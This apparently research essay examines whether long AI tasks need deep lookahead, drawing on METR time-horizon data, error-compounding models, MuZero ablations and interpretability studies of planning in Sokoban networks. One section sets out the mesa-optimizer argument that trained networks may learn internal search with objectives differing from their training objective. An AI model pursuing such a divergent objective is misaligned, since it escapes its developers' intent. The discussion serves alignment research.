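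Many steps may not need valuing. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of token positions carry a useful training signal in models trained with GRPO, PPO or RLOO. Running rollouts only at those positions would take far less compute, provided that a program can identify them in advance.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If reinforcement learning depends on successes that the base model already produces, it may only make them more frequent. Yue et al. argued for this view in 2025 using measurements of pass@k. Trained models did better than their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given enough attempts. He et al. saw the same pattern in the methods they compared with ROVER. DAPO, for example, fell behind the base model on the 2025 AIME after four attempts.

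ROVER may be a counterexample, since it stayed ahead of the 8-billion-parameter base model up to 256 attempts. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time, and a model can raise its pass@256 just by varying its answers more. More varied answers can't explain ROVER's higher pass@1, or its especially large lead on HMMT, where the answers are not limited to a thousand numbers.

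The 1.5-billion-parameter model had less room for improvement. ROVER raised its pass@64 from 79.8 to 80.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 58.3 to 64.4 per cent on the 2025 AIME, but on MATH, an easier benchmark, the score fell from 97.3 to 97.1 per cent.

He and colleagues also report that ROVER found new strategies. For one AIME problem, they drew 32 responses from each model and had another language model group them by strategy. ROVER used four strategies, while the base model and the GRPO-trained model each used two. But a strategy that appears in 2 per cent of a model's responses would be missing from 32 samples about half the time, so the base model may also be able to produce the other two. On Countdown, the number puzzle, some of the variety is superficial. ROVER found 17 equations that make 70 from 21, 35, 1 and 14, but they all add 14, 21 and 35 and use the 1 to multiply or divide.

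A base model gives every token a positive probability, so it could produce any response given enough attempts. The dispute is about how many attempts a response must take before it counts as out of reach, and 256 attempts are too few to distinguish a solution that the base model finds once in 100,000 attempts from one that it finds once in 10^9.

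## Decision depth and human completion time

A model finishes a mathematics problem once it has written an answer, whereas an agent repairing software repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times. Researchers often state the length of such tasks in human completion time, which is how long a skilled person needs. By this measure, the length of the tasks that the best agents can complete has grown from minutes to days since 2023.

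Whether this growth counts against short lookahead depends on the decision depth of long tasks, which is the number of choices an agent has to weigh together to get the first one right. If eight hours of human work requires weighing hundreds of choices together, an agent that completes it must in some way look far ahead. But the decision depth may be only one or two if the agent can choose each step well when it gets there.

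### How METR measures task length

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the scale in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to do each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until late 2026. They report that a task typically had about four human attempts, and that METR had no valid human time for 29 per cent of the tasks and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

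METR then has each AI agent attempt every task several times and fits the curve

log [p/(1 − p)] = α − β · log_2 t,

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and α and β are fitted to the agent's results. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the value at which p is 0.8. On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its odds of success therefore fell by about a third each time the human time doubled.

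GPT-4, from 2023, has a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That report is second-hand, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new, much longer tasks as estimates.

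Estimates of the horizons are less certain than their trend. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

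### What an hour of human work contains

Human completion time doesn't measure how many actions a task takes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and revise, and they have less to look up. Human time also depends on what the person already knows. METR's tasks are self-contained, so its two-hour tasks are best thought of as taking a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might make the same choices in a fraction of the time.

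The scale requires the parts of a task to be connected in some way. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

When each fix reveals the next problem, later fixes depend on earlier ones, but the decision depth can still be one. The agent can't weigh a fix for a problem it hasn't seen yet, so it needs a good memory and sound judgement about the next fix. A programmer choosing a data format on the first morning, however, has to think through several later choices to get it right, because the wrong format works until the last component has to read it. Both jobs might take a person four hours, and METR's scale would then give them the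 same length.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how difficulty for AI agents varies with human completion time by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems in the data. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, whereas one would expect a steady rise if longer times reliably meant more dependent choices. Difficulty rises again above 30 minutes, but the curve can't show whether these longer tasks are harder because of depth, accumulated errors or the knowledge they require.

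### Small errors over many steps

A long task can be hard even if it requires no planning. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability p^n, which falls to one half at n = ln 0.5/ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
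| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long without looking further ahead. Correcting errors has the same effect. If an agent with 99 per cent accuracy per step corrects nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 693.

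*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution alone by supplying both the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. On every turn, it was told which words to look up and had to add their numbers to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on a single turn still failed on long runs, though larger models lasted more turns before failing.

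Accuracy per step also fell as a run went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but having them reason in writing before each answer largely did. In a test of how many steps a model could complete in a single reply, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and the next-best model, Claude Sonnet 4, 432.

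*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) extended reliable execution to a much longer task, the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small language model for one move at a time, chose each move by a vote among several answers, and made no mistakes. To have an even chance of completing that many moves without a mistake, a system must make less than one uncorrected error per 1.5 million moves. The prompt contained the rule for choosing the next move, so the task required no lookahead despite its length.

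### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applies similar reasoning to METR's scale. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The probability of success is then

p(t) = 2^(−t/T_50),

where T_50 is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 · T_50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord found that this fitted METR's early data fairly well. He suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, with the whole task failing if any of them does.

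Later models fit less well. The horizons for o3 and GPT-5 in the table come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that tracks METR's results. All three rows use METR's original suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min |

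The prediction is too high by a factor of 1.5 for o3 and 3.4 for Opus 4.5. Three AI models can't establish a trend, but all the errors are in the same direction. The falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed can't explain them, because an agent that fails more often late in a task would do better on short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and these agents do worse.

A more likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had the same chance of failing in each minute of every task, its chance of success in this range would be between 40 and 63 per cent. Over METR's usual six runs per task, it would then get the same result every time on at most 7 per cent of the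 tasks, but the observed share was about two-thirds. Most of its failures were therefore not random slips that become more likely as tasks get longer. Some tasks contained an obstacle that stopped GPT-5 every time, perhaps missing knowledge or a choice that needed lookahead.

OpenAI's data on its own research work lead to a similar conclusion. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours and 35 per cent of those that would take 4 to 8 hours. If the failure rate per hour were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, giving about 21 per cent for the longer tasks. The kind of work made a bigger difference than its length. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training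 runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run and serve models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

### Tasks graded by plan length or lookahead

The opposing view is that long tasks do contain deep decisions, and that benchmarks should grade tasks directly by depth. ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, comes with an expert planner, so researchers can sort its tasks by the number of steps in the expert's plan. *SERO* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents based on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Its method, also called SERO, returns to a point in one of the agent's failed attempts, lets the expert finish the task from there, and trains the agent on the expert's actions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

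| Training method and test tasks | Plans of up to 5 steps | 6 steps | 7 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, familiar tasks | 90.4 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| SERO, familiar tasks | 98.7 | 98.4 | 90.1 |
| Standard, unfamiliar tasks | 89.0 | 91.9 | 83.5 |
| SERO, unfamiliar tasks | 95.2 | 91.6 | 87.3 |

In three of the four rows, agents did 5 to 9 points worse on the longest plans than on the shortest. This is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because the margins of error for the longest plans reach 7 points and the range of lengths is narrow. Longer plans in ALFWorld also mostly just have more subtasks. An agent that has to heat an egg and put it on a table can find the egg before planning how to use the microwave.

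Rong and colleagues also trained the agent on only the first of the expert's corrective actions. Success on unfamiliar tasks fell from 88.0 to 83.9 per cent, whereas training on the expert's whole continuation raised it to 91.7 per cent. The difference may have arisen because the later steps were harder, or because the agent needed more practice at them. Neither explanation requires the first decision to depend on the later ones.

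Puzzles allow a wider range of lengths. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The number of moves did not reliably predict where this happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. In a river crossing, some passengers have to come back before everyone can get across, so a good move can look like a step backwards. The failure is therefore consistent with limited lookahead, although the researchers suggest that the model had seen few such puzzles in training.

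*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) disputed these results. Solutions to the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles were longer than the models could output, and some of the larger river crossings had no solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves instead of listing them, models could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles on which they had scored zero. The collapse on that puzzle was largely due to execution and output length, as Meyerson and colleagues' million correct moves also suggest. Neither factor explains the failure on the short river crossing.

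ARC-AGI-3 is a newer set of small games without instructions, in which the agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gain came from changing how the system handles its record of the game, which suggests that memory limited the model more than lookahead did in the standard test.

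METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", using 16 properties such as whether the agent can make irreversible mistakes and whether the environment changes while it works. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Lookahead is more valuable when mistakes are irreversible, because the agent can't try an option and undo it. But none of the 16 properties measures the number of dependent choices, so the ratings mix depth with other difficulties.

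The newest models show the same shortfall in tests of real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that agents can complete, because benchmarks favour work that a program can mark as right or wrong.

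These failures are evidence against using METR's horizons as a measure of work in general, but they are weaker evidence of decision depth. A model may produce a useless test because it doesn't know what METR's staff need, or because nothing during the work shows whether one design is better than another. Looking further ahead wouldn't help in the second case. The effective horizon assumes that every rollout ends in a score, but the score for something like a new research direction may come years later or never.

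### Choices that change the outcome

A more direct method is to search a model's output for the choices that affect its final answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, cut a response at each token, had the model finish it many times from there, and looked for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers. They call the tokens where this happens forking tokens, and some were surprising, such as punctuation marks.

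Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used an indicator that is easier to compute, the entropy of the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possibilities. Most tokens in a mathematical solution are nearly certain. A model with 8 billion parameters trained only on the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy did about as well as with normal training, and one with 32 billion did 11 points better on the 2025 AIME. But entropy can be high even when the choice doesn't affect the answer, as between "so" and "thus", and a fifth of an 8,000-token solution is still 1,600 tokens.

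In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a model's solution affected the final answer. They had the model continue 100 times from each sentence, and compared the final answers when it kept the sentence with those when it wrote something different in its place. A few sentences had much larger effects than the rest, mostly those in which the model set out a plan, or doubted its work and went back.

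These studies suggest that a response of thousands of tokens contains far fewer consequential choices than tokens, so its nominal horizon overstates the number of decisions. The number of consequential choices is still not the same as the decision depth. In the earlier ten-step tree, all ten choices matter, but an agent can get each one right by looking one step ahead.

Resampling one choice at a time can even mislead, as in the earlier three-action trap, where the best first choice looks worse until the agent compares pairs of choices. None of the three studies tested for this.

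There is less evidence about agents that use tools. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents to work for up to 75 rounds of searching and reading. They write that one early decision can determine the whole later search, including which sources the agent trusts. They offer this as an explanation for why training stalls, not as a measurement.

### Measuring an effective horizon for agents

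As of the end of November 2026, no one seems to have published an effective horizon for tasks that take people hours. The parts of such a study exist, however. Rong and colleagues' software, for example, can already restore an agent's situation, take one expert action and let the agent carry on. A full measurement could adapt GORP as follows:

1. Choose tasks that a program can score and whose state it can save and restore. Include human completion times from ten minutes to several days, with several kinds of work at each length.
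2. Stop the agent before each command and have it propose three different next actions. Add a fourth from an expert's solution, since no amount of lookahead helps if the right action is missing from the list.
3. For a lookahead of one, take each of the four actions in turn, let the agent finish the task m times after each, and settle on the action with the highest success rate. For a lookahead of two, do the same with all 16 pairs of actions.
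4. Increase k and m until the settled actions succeed, in fresh runs, at least 95 per cent as often as the best known method. The true optimum is unknown for most real tasks.
5. Find the smallest value of k + log_4 m that achieves this, and compare it, and k on its own, with human completion time.

If k stayed at one or two while human time rose from minutes to days, something other than decision depth would be making the tasks long. If k rose with human time, METR's horizons would be evidence of increasingly deep planning. If only m rose, good and bad actions would be getting harder to tell apart. The result would hold only for the agent that supplies the rollouts, as with the pretrained policies in Atari.

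The main obstacle is the number of runs required. A task with 50 decision points, four actions and eight rollouts per action takes 1,600 runs at a lookahead of one and 25,600 at a lookahead of three. Telling a 50 per cent success rate from 60 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 200 rollouts per action, or 40,000 runs for one task at a lookahead of one. A first study could sample five decision points per task and record how often the best action changes when the lookahead goes from one to two. With 200 rollouts per action sequence, that would take 20,000 runs per task, and fewer if the study stopped testing clearly bad actions early.

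Such a study would also need to separate bad decisions from bad execution. Sinha and colleagues' method suggests giving the agent the expert's complete plan and having it only carry the plan out, as a control. If the agent still fails a task, that task is too hard for it to execute, and researchers can't infer from those failures how far ahead it needs to look.

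## Whether short lookahead rules out internal search

Even a complete measurement of the effective horizon for software agents would show only how many actions an experimenter has to compare, not what the agent computes before it acts. A network that chooses the right action may have stored the answer during training, or it may work through several possible plans every time. According to a well-known argument, varied, complicated tasks favour networks that plan. Short effective horizons suggest that an agent can solve a long task without comparing long plans, which seems to weaken that argument.

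### The argument for learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective the system itself contains. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good network weights, and if the resulting network also searches, it is called a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues see this as a safety problem because the network's objective may differ from the one used to train it. Hubinger gave the same definition of an optimizer in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP.

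Their main argument compares two ways of finding good actions. Training can tune the network's responses in advance, or the network can work out its action on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues measure both kinds of work in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose a task has N variants that each need a completely different policy, and training can do P bits of work in total. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search costs f(x) of those bits. Each variant then receives

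(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Training has to divide its tuning among all N variants, but the network can apply its whole search to whichever variant it faces.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², for instance, the best amount of search grows with N as follows.

| Variants (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per variant with search | Bits per variant without search |
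|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

In a toy model that Hubinger and colleagues say has many questionable assumptions, search is nearly useless with one variant but gives ten times as many bits with a thousand. The model doesn't include the nominal horizon T, so the argument depends on variety rather than horizon length.

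Task length matters in their other argument, which is about compression. Training tends to favour simple networks, and a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter to describe than every turn of the route through a long maze. A learning algorithm with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might therefore produce a maze solver even if it trains on a single maze. A commenter in *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that systems with short descriptions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one. The whole system must have a short description, including its search procedure and not just its goal.

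Hubinger and colleagues don't expect models to learn internal search for every task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, and a penalty on running time favours answers worked out in advance. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which also favoured stored heuristics. The exceptions were chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs had a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if DQN could learn to play chess well, its network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

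### The reply from short effective horizons

In 104 of Laidlaw and colleagues' 155 benchmark tasks, an agent plays perfectly if it always takes the action with the highest random-policy value. A network could store or approximate these values and choose the action with the highest value at each step. If one step of lookahead is enough to solve a 100-step puzzle, training need not produce a network that compares 100-step plans.

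This is a good reply to anyone who infers internal search from length alone. It doesn't answer the argument from variety, because each of the 155 tasks is a single variant, such as one Procgen level with the same starting state every time. N in Hubinger and colleagues' formula is then 1, the case in which search helps least. Both views predict little internal search on these tasks, so the measurements can't distinguish between them. The compression argument can apply to a single variant, but only if the solution is long and irregular enough that a search procedure is simpler to describe than the solution itself.

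### Three places where search can happen

The effective horizon measures how much a learning algorithm searches during training. A program can also search when it acts, using either a planner that people wrote or a procedure that its network has learned.

| Place | What compares the options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The learning algorithm, by playing episodes | GORP tries every sequence of k actions and settles the best first action |
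| An explicit planner, when acting | A search program, using a simulator or a learned model | A backgammon program plays out each legal move thousands of times |
| The network or its written reasoning, when acting | A procedure learned in training | A language model writes out two approaches and drops one |

A program can use rollouts to compare actions during play or during training. Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon program runs rollouts at every position during play. GORP finishes its rollouts in training, so the policy it returns does no search, however large H was.

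A task's effective horizon H can be much larger than the depth of search an agent does when acting. In a fifty-step combination lock, H is close to 50, but once training has found the code, a network only has to store the fifty button presses and can repeat them without searching.

A task that needs only short lookahead can still require internal search. Suppose an agent sees a map of a new maze in every episode and has to choose between two doors, only one of which connects to the exit. It earns 1 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one. In any particular maze, trying each door once reveals the right one, so k, m and H are all 1. Adding a hundred idle steps after the choice would not change these values. But a trained network facing an unfamiliar maze can't try both doors, so it has to trace the paths on the map, and the amount of tracing grows with the size of the maze.

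The stochastic effective horizon H̄ does not capture this difficulty either. If the maze is part of a random starting state, the right door is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so the gap is 1 and H̄ is also 1. In the SQIRL theorem, the difficulty appears only in D, the amount of data the regression method needs to learn which door is right. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe a real example in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. A simple network will have difficulty predicting the value of every possible chess position, whereas a planning algorithm can search the moves from the current position.

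Large and small effective horizons can each occur with or without heavy computation when acting:

| | A stored answer is enough | The agent has to work out a new answer each time |
|---|---|---|
| Small H | The ten-step tree that pays for each right action | Two doors in a new maze every episode |
| Large H | A lock with a fixed code | A lock whose code is the solution to a new puzzle every episode |

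### MuZero with less planning

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied explicit planning by removing parts of it from MuZero. This DeepMind program learns a model of its task and runs a tree search in that model before each action, simulating 10 to 150 lines of play depending on the task. A network estimates the value at the end of each line. During training, the search chooses the actions that produce new data, and its results serve as targets for a policy network, which learns to choose similar actions without search.

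Four of the eight tasks were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small version of Pac-Man called Minipacman, and 9×9 Go. Three more involved making simulated bodies swing up a double pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah) and stand up (Humanoid). The last was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. The first three columns of scores come from tests in which the policy network acted without a planner. The last column comes from a separate experiment and gives the rank correlation between the score and the depth of the search tree in training.

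| Task | Deep search for training targets only | Deep search for training actions only | Deep search for both | Correlation with tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | −0.14 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | −0.01 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.27 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 0.52 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | −0.88 |
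| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 0.59 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 0.96 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 | – |

A version with only one step of lookahead for its training targets, and no other planning, had a median of 46.7. Switching off the planner in the final test lowered the median by only about 10 points. Most of the benefit of deeper planning therefore came through training.

Acrobot and Go were the clear exceptions. Removing the planner at test time cut the Acrobot score by two-thirds. In Go, it reduced the share of games won against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, from 72 to 40 per cent. The effect was also large in Sokoban, where the share of unsolved levels rose from 3 to 15 per cent. Hamrick and colleagues don't count Sokoban as an exception, and its score of 88.1 makes the effect look small.

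Hamrick and colleagues tested the effect of depth by limiting the search tree in training to one, two, three or five steps, or leaving it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. Deeper trees helped in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Go and Sokoban, but consistently lowered the score in Minipacman. Two steps were enough for reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, where they had expected deep trees to matter most. The correlations in the table measure how consistently depth helped, not how much.

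In another experiment, the planner explored different actions only at the first step and then followed the policy network's choices, which is close to one-step lookahead with rollouts from a trained policy. In seven of the eight tasks, Hamrick and colleagues found no effect of exploring further down the tree. In Go, further exploration seemed to help, but the evidence was marginal (p = 0.06).

These results support the view that short lookahead is often enough with a good estimate of what follows, but they also show that its success depends heavily on that estimate. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search in the tests with a breadth-first search that used the value estimates but ignored the policy network. Scores collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator. In Sokoban, comparing the estimated values of all five actions one step ahead did much worse than following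 the policy network without search. They attribute this to large errors in the value estimates for actions that the policy rarely takes.

More planning did not help much either. With 625 simulations per action in the learned model, the median score was 4.7 points lower than in the normal setting. With a perfect simulator, extra simulations added only about 2 points.

The policy network still solved 85 per cent of Sokoban levels without a planner, but the study didn't examine how. The network could have used stored rules of thumb or a search of its own. MuZero's learned model for Sokoban also contained a type of recurrent network in which other researchers have since found internal plans, so even a shallow tree search may have included some planning within each imagined step.

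### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a network that keeps a set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them several times before each move. They trained it with an ordinary policy-gradient method, without a simulator or a search program. After a billion steps, it solved 99 per cent of new Sokoban levels, compared with 84 per cent for I2A, a network designed to predict future states.

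Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. When they forced the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels, as one would expect if it used the time to improve a plan. After training on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. A high score alone would be weaker evidence, because an ordinary convolutional network without recurrence, which can't carry a plan from one step to the next, solved 92 per cent of levels.

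Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the network's activity. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activity at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next enter that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

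As the network computed, the routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and sometimes switched to a longer path when the obvious one was blocked. The predictions became steadily more accurate during five forced idle steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, in per cent. The control used alterations of similar size from random probes.

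| Altered layer | Player's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because a network could contain information about its future moves without using it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a separately trained DRC network. They found 59 channels that store the planned directions of boxes and the player. When they stopped these channels from carrying information between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

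1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the player.
2. Its weights extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and turn when a route can't continue straight.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps.
4. Where routes conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

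The researchers used this account to choose which weights to change. Multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They found the same mechanism in four other trained networks.

It is less clear whether this makes the network an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network forms and revises plans, but their definition also requires it to score the options by an explicit objective. Competition between routes by strength of activity may or may not count as such scoring. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

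The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers and mostly from one network design, whose grid of numbers matches the Sokoban board. Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both studies of the network's internals. Bush and colleagues report further evidence of planning in Minipacman and in a different Sokoban network, and they cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found look-ahead in a chess-playing agent. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the Sokoban findings, including the search from both ends, as results for AI agents to rediscover, which tests the agents but doesn't independently confirm the findings.

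Sokoban is a good test of the argument from variety because every level is new, so a stored list of moves is useless. Training produced internal planning in Sokoban agents, although episodes last at most 120 steps, fewer than in some of the 155 benchmark tasks. No one seems to have measured the effective horizon H for these levels, so the result doesn't yet show whether internal planning can develop when H is short.

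### Search in written reasoning

A language model can also search in the text it writes before answering. Hubinger and colleagues expected that networks would learn search more easily if they could save and recall intermediate results. Written reasoning lets a model do this. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to correct itself as it reasons. This suggests search, but a model can correct one line of reasoning without comparing it with others.

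Search of this kind can shorten the effective horizon. Suppose that after a good first step, a model without search finishes a problem once in 1,000 attempts, while one that tries several approaches in its reasoning finishes it once in ten. The number of rollouts needed for an even chance of seeing a success falls from 693 to 7. An experimenter who measures H with the second model's rollouts will find a small value because the model searches. A small H is therefore evidence that a task is simple only if the rollout policy is simple too, which is true of random play but may not be true of a pretrained reasoning model.

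### Measuring both in the same levels

If a fixed task has a small H under random play, an agent can solve it without any search, and a learning algorithm can find such an agent with a feasible amount of training. A small H doesn't show that a particular trained network works without search, or that stored answers will be enough when the task varies. A large H shows only that good behaviour is hard to find by random trial. A network that solves many unfamiliar variants of such a task at the first attempt has probably learned a general procedure, but the evidence for this is its success on those variants, not the size of H.

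Sokoban would allow researchers to measure H and internal search together. Three boxes on 36 open squares give at most 235,620 states, so the program behind the 155 benchmark tables could process thousands of levels of that size. Even four boxes on 64 open squares give only about 38 million states, within the range of the existing tables. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Compute k and H for each level, and form groups of levels that need about the same number of moves but differ in H. Keep a small reward for each box on a target, because with a single reward for finishing, k would always be 1.
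2. From each group, draw training sets of 1, 100 and 10,000 levels, and train DRC networks on them without a planner.
3. Train until every network solves nearly all its own levels. Guez and colleagues found that networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, so equal training time would confuse poor learning with lack of planning.
4. Measure internal search by the gain from extra ticks and by interventions on the planned route. Then add a wall across the usual route and see whether the network finds another one.

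Probes alone wouldn't be enough in step 4, because they could also predict the moves of a network that has memorised its route. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, internal search should become more common as the number of training levels grows, even where H is small. If short effective horizons make search unnecessary, it should stay rare in the groups with small H, however many levels the network trains on.

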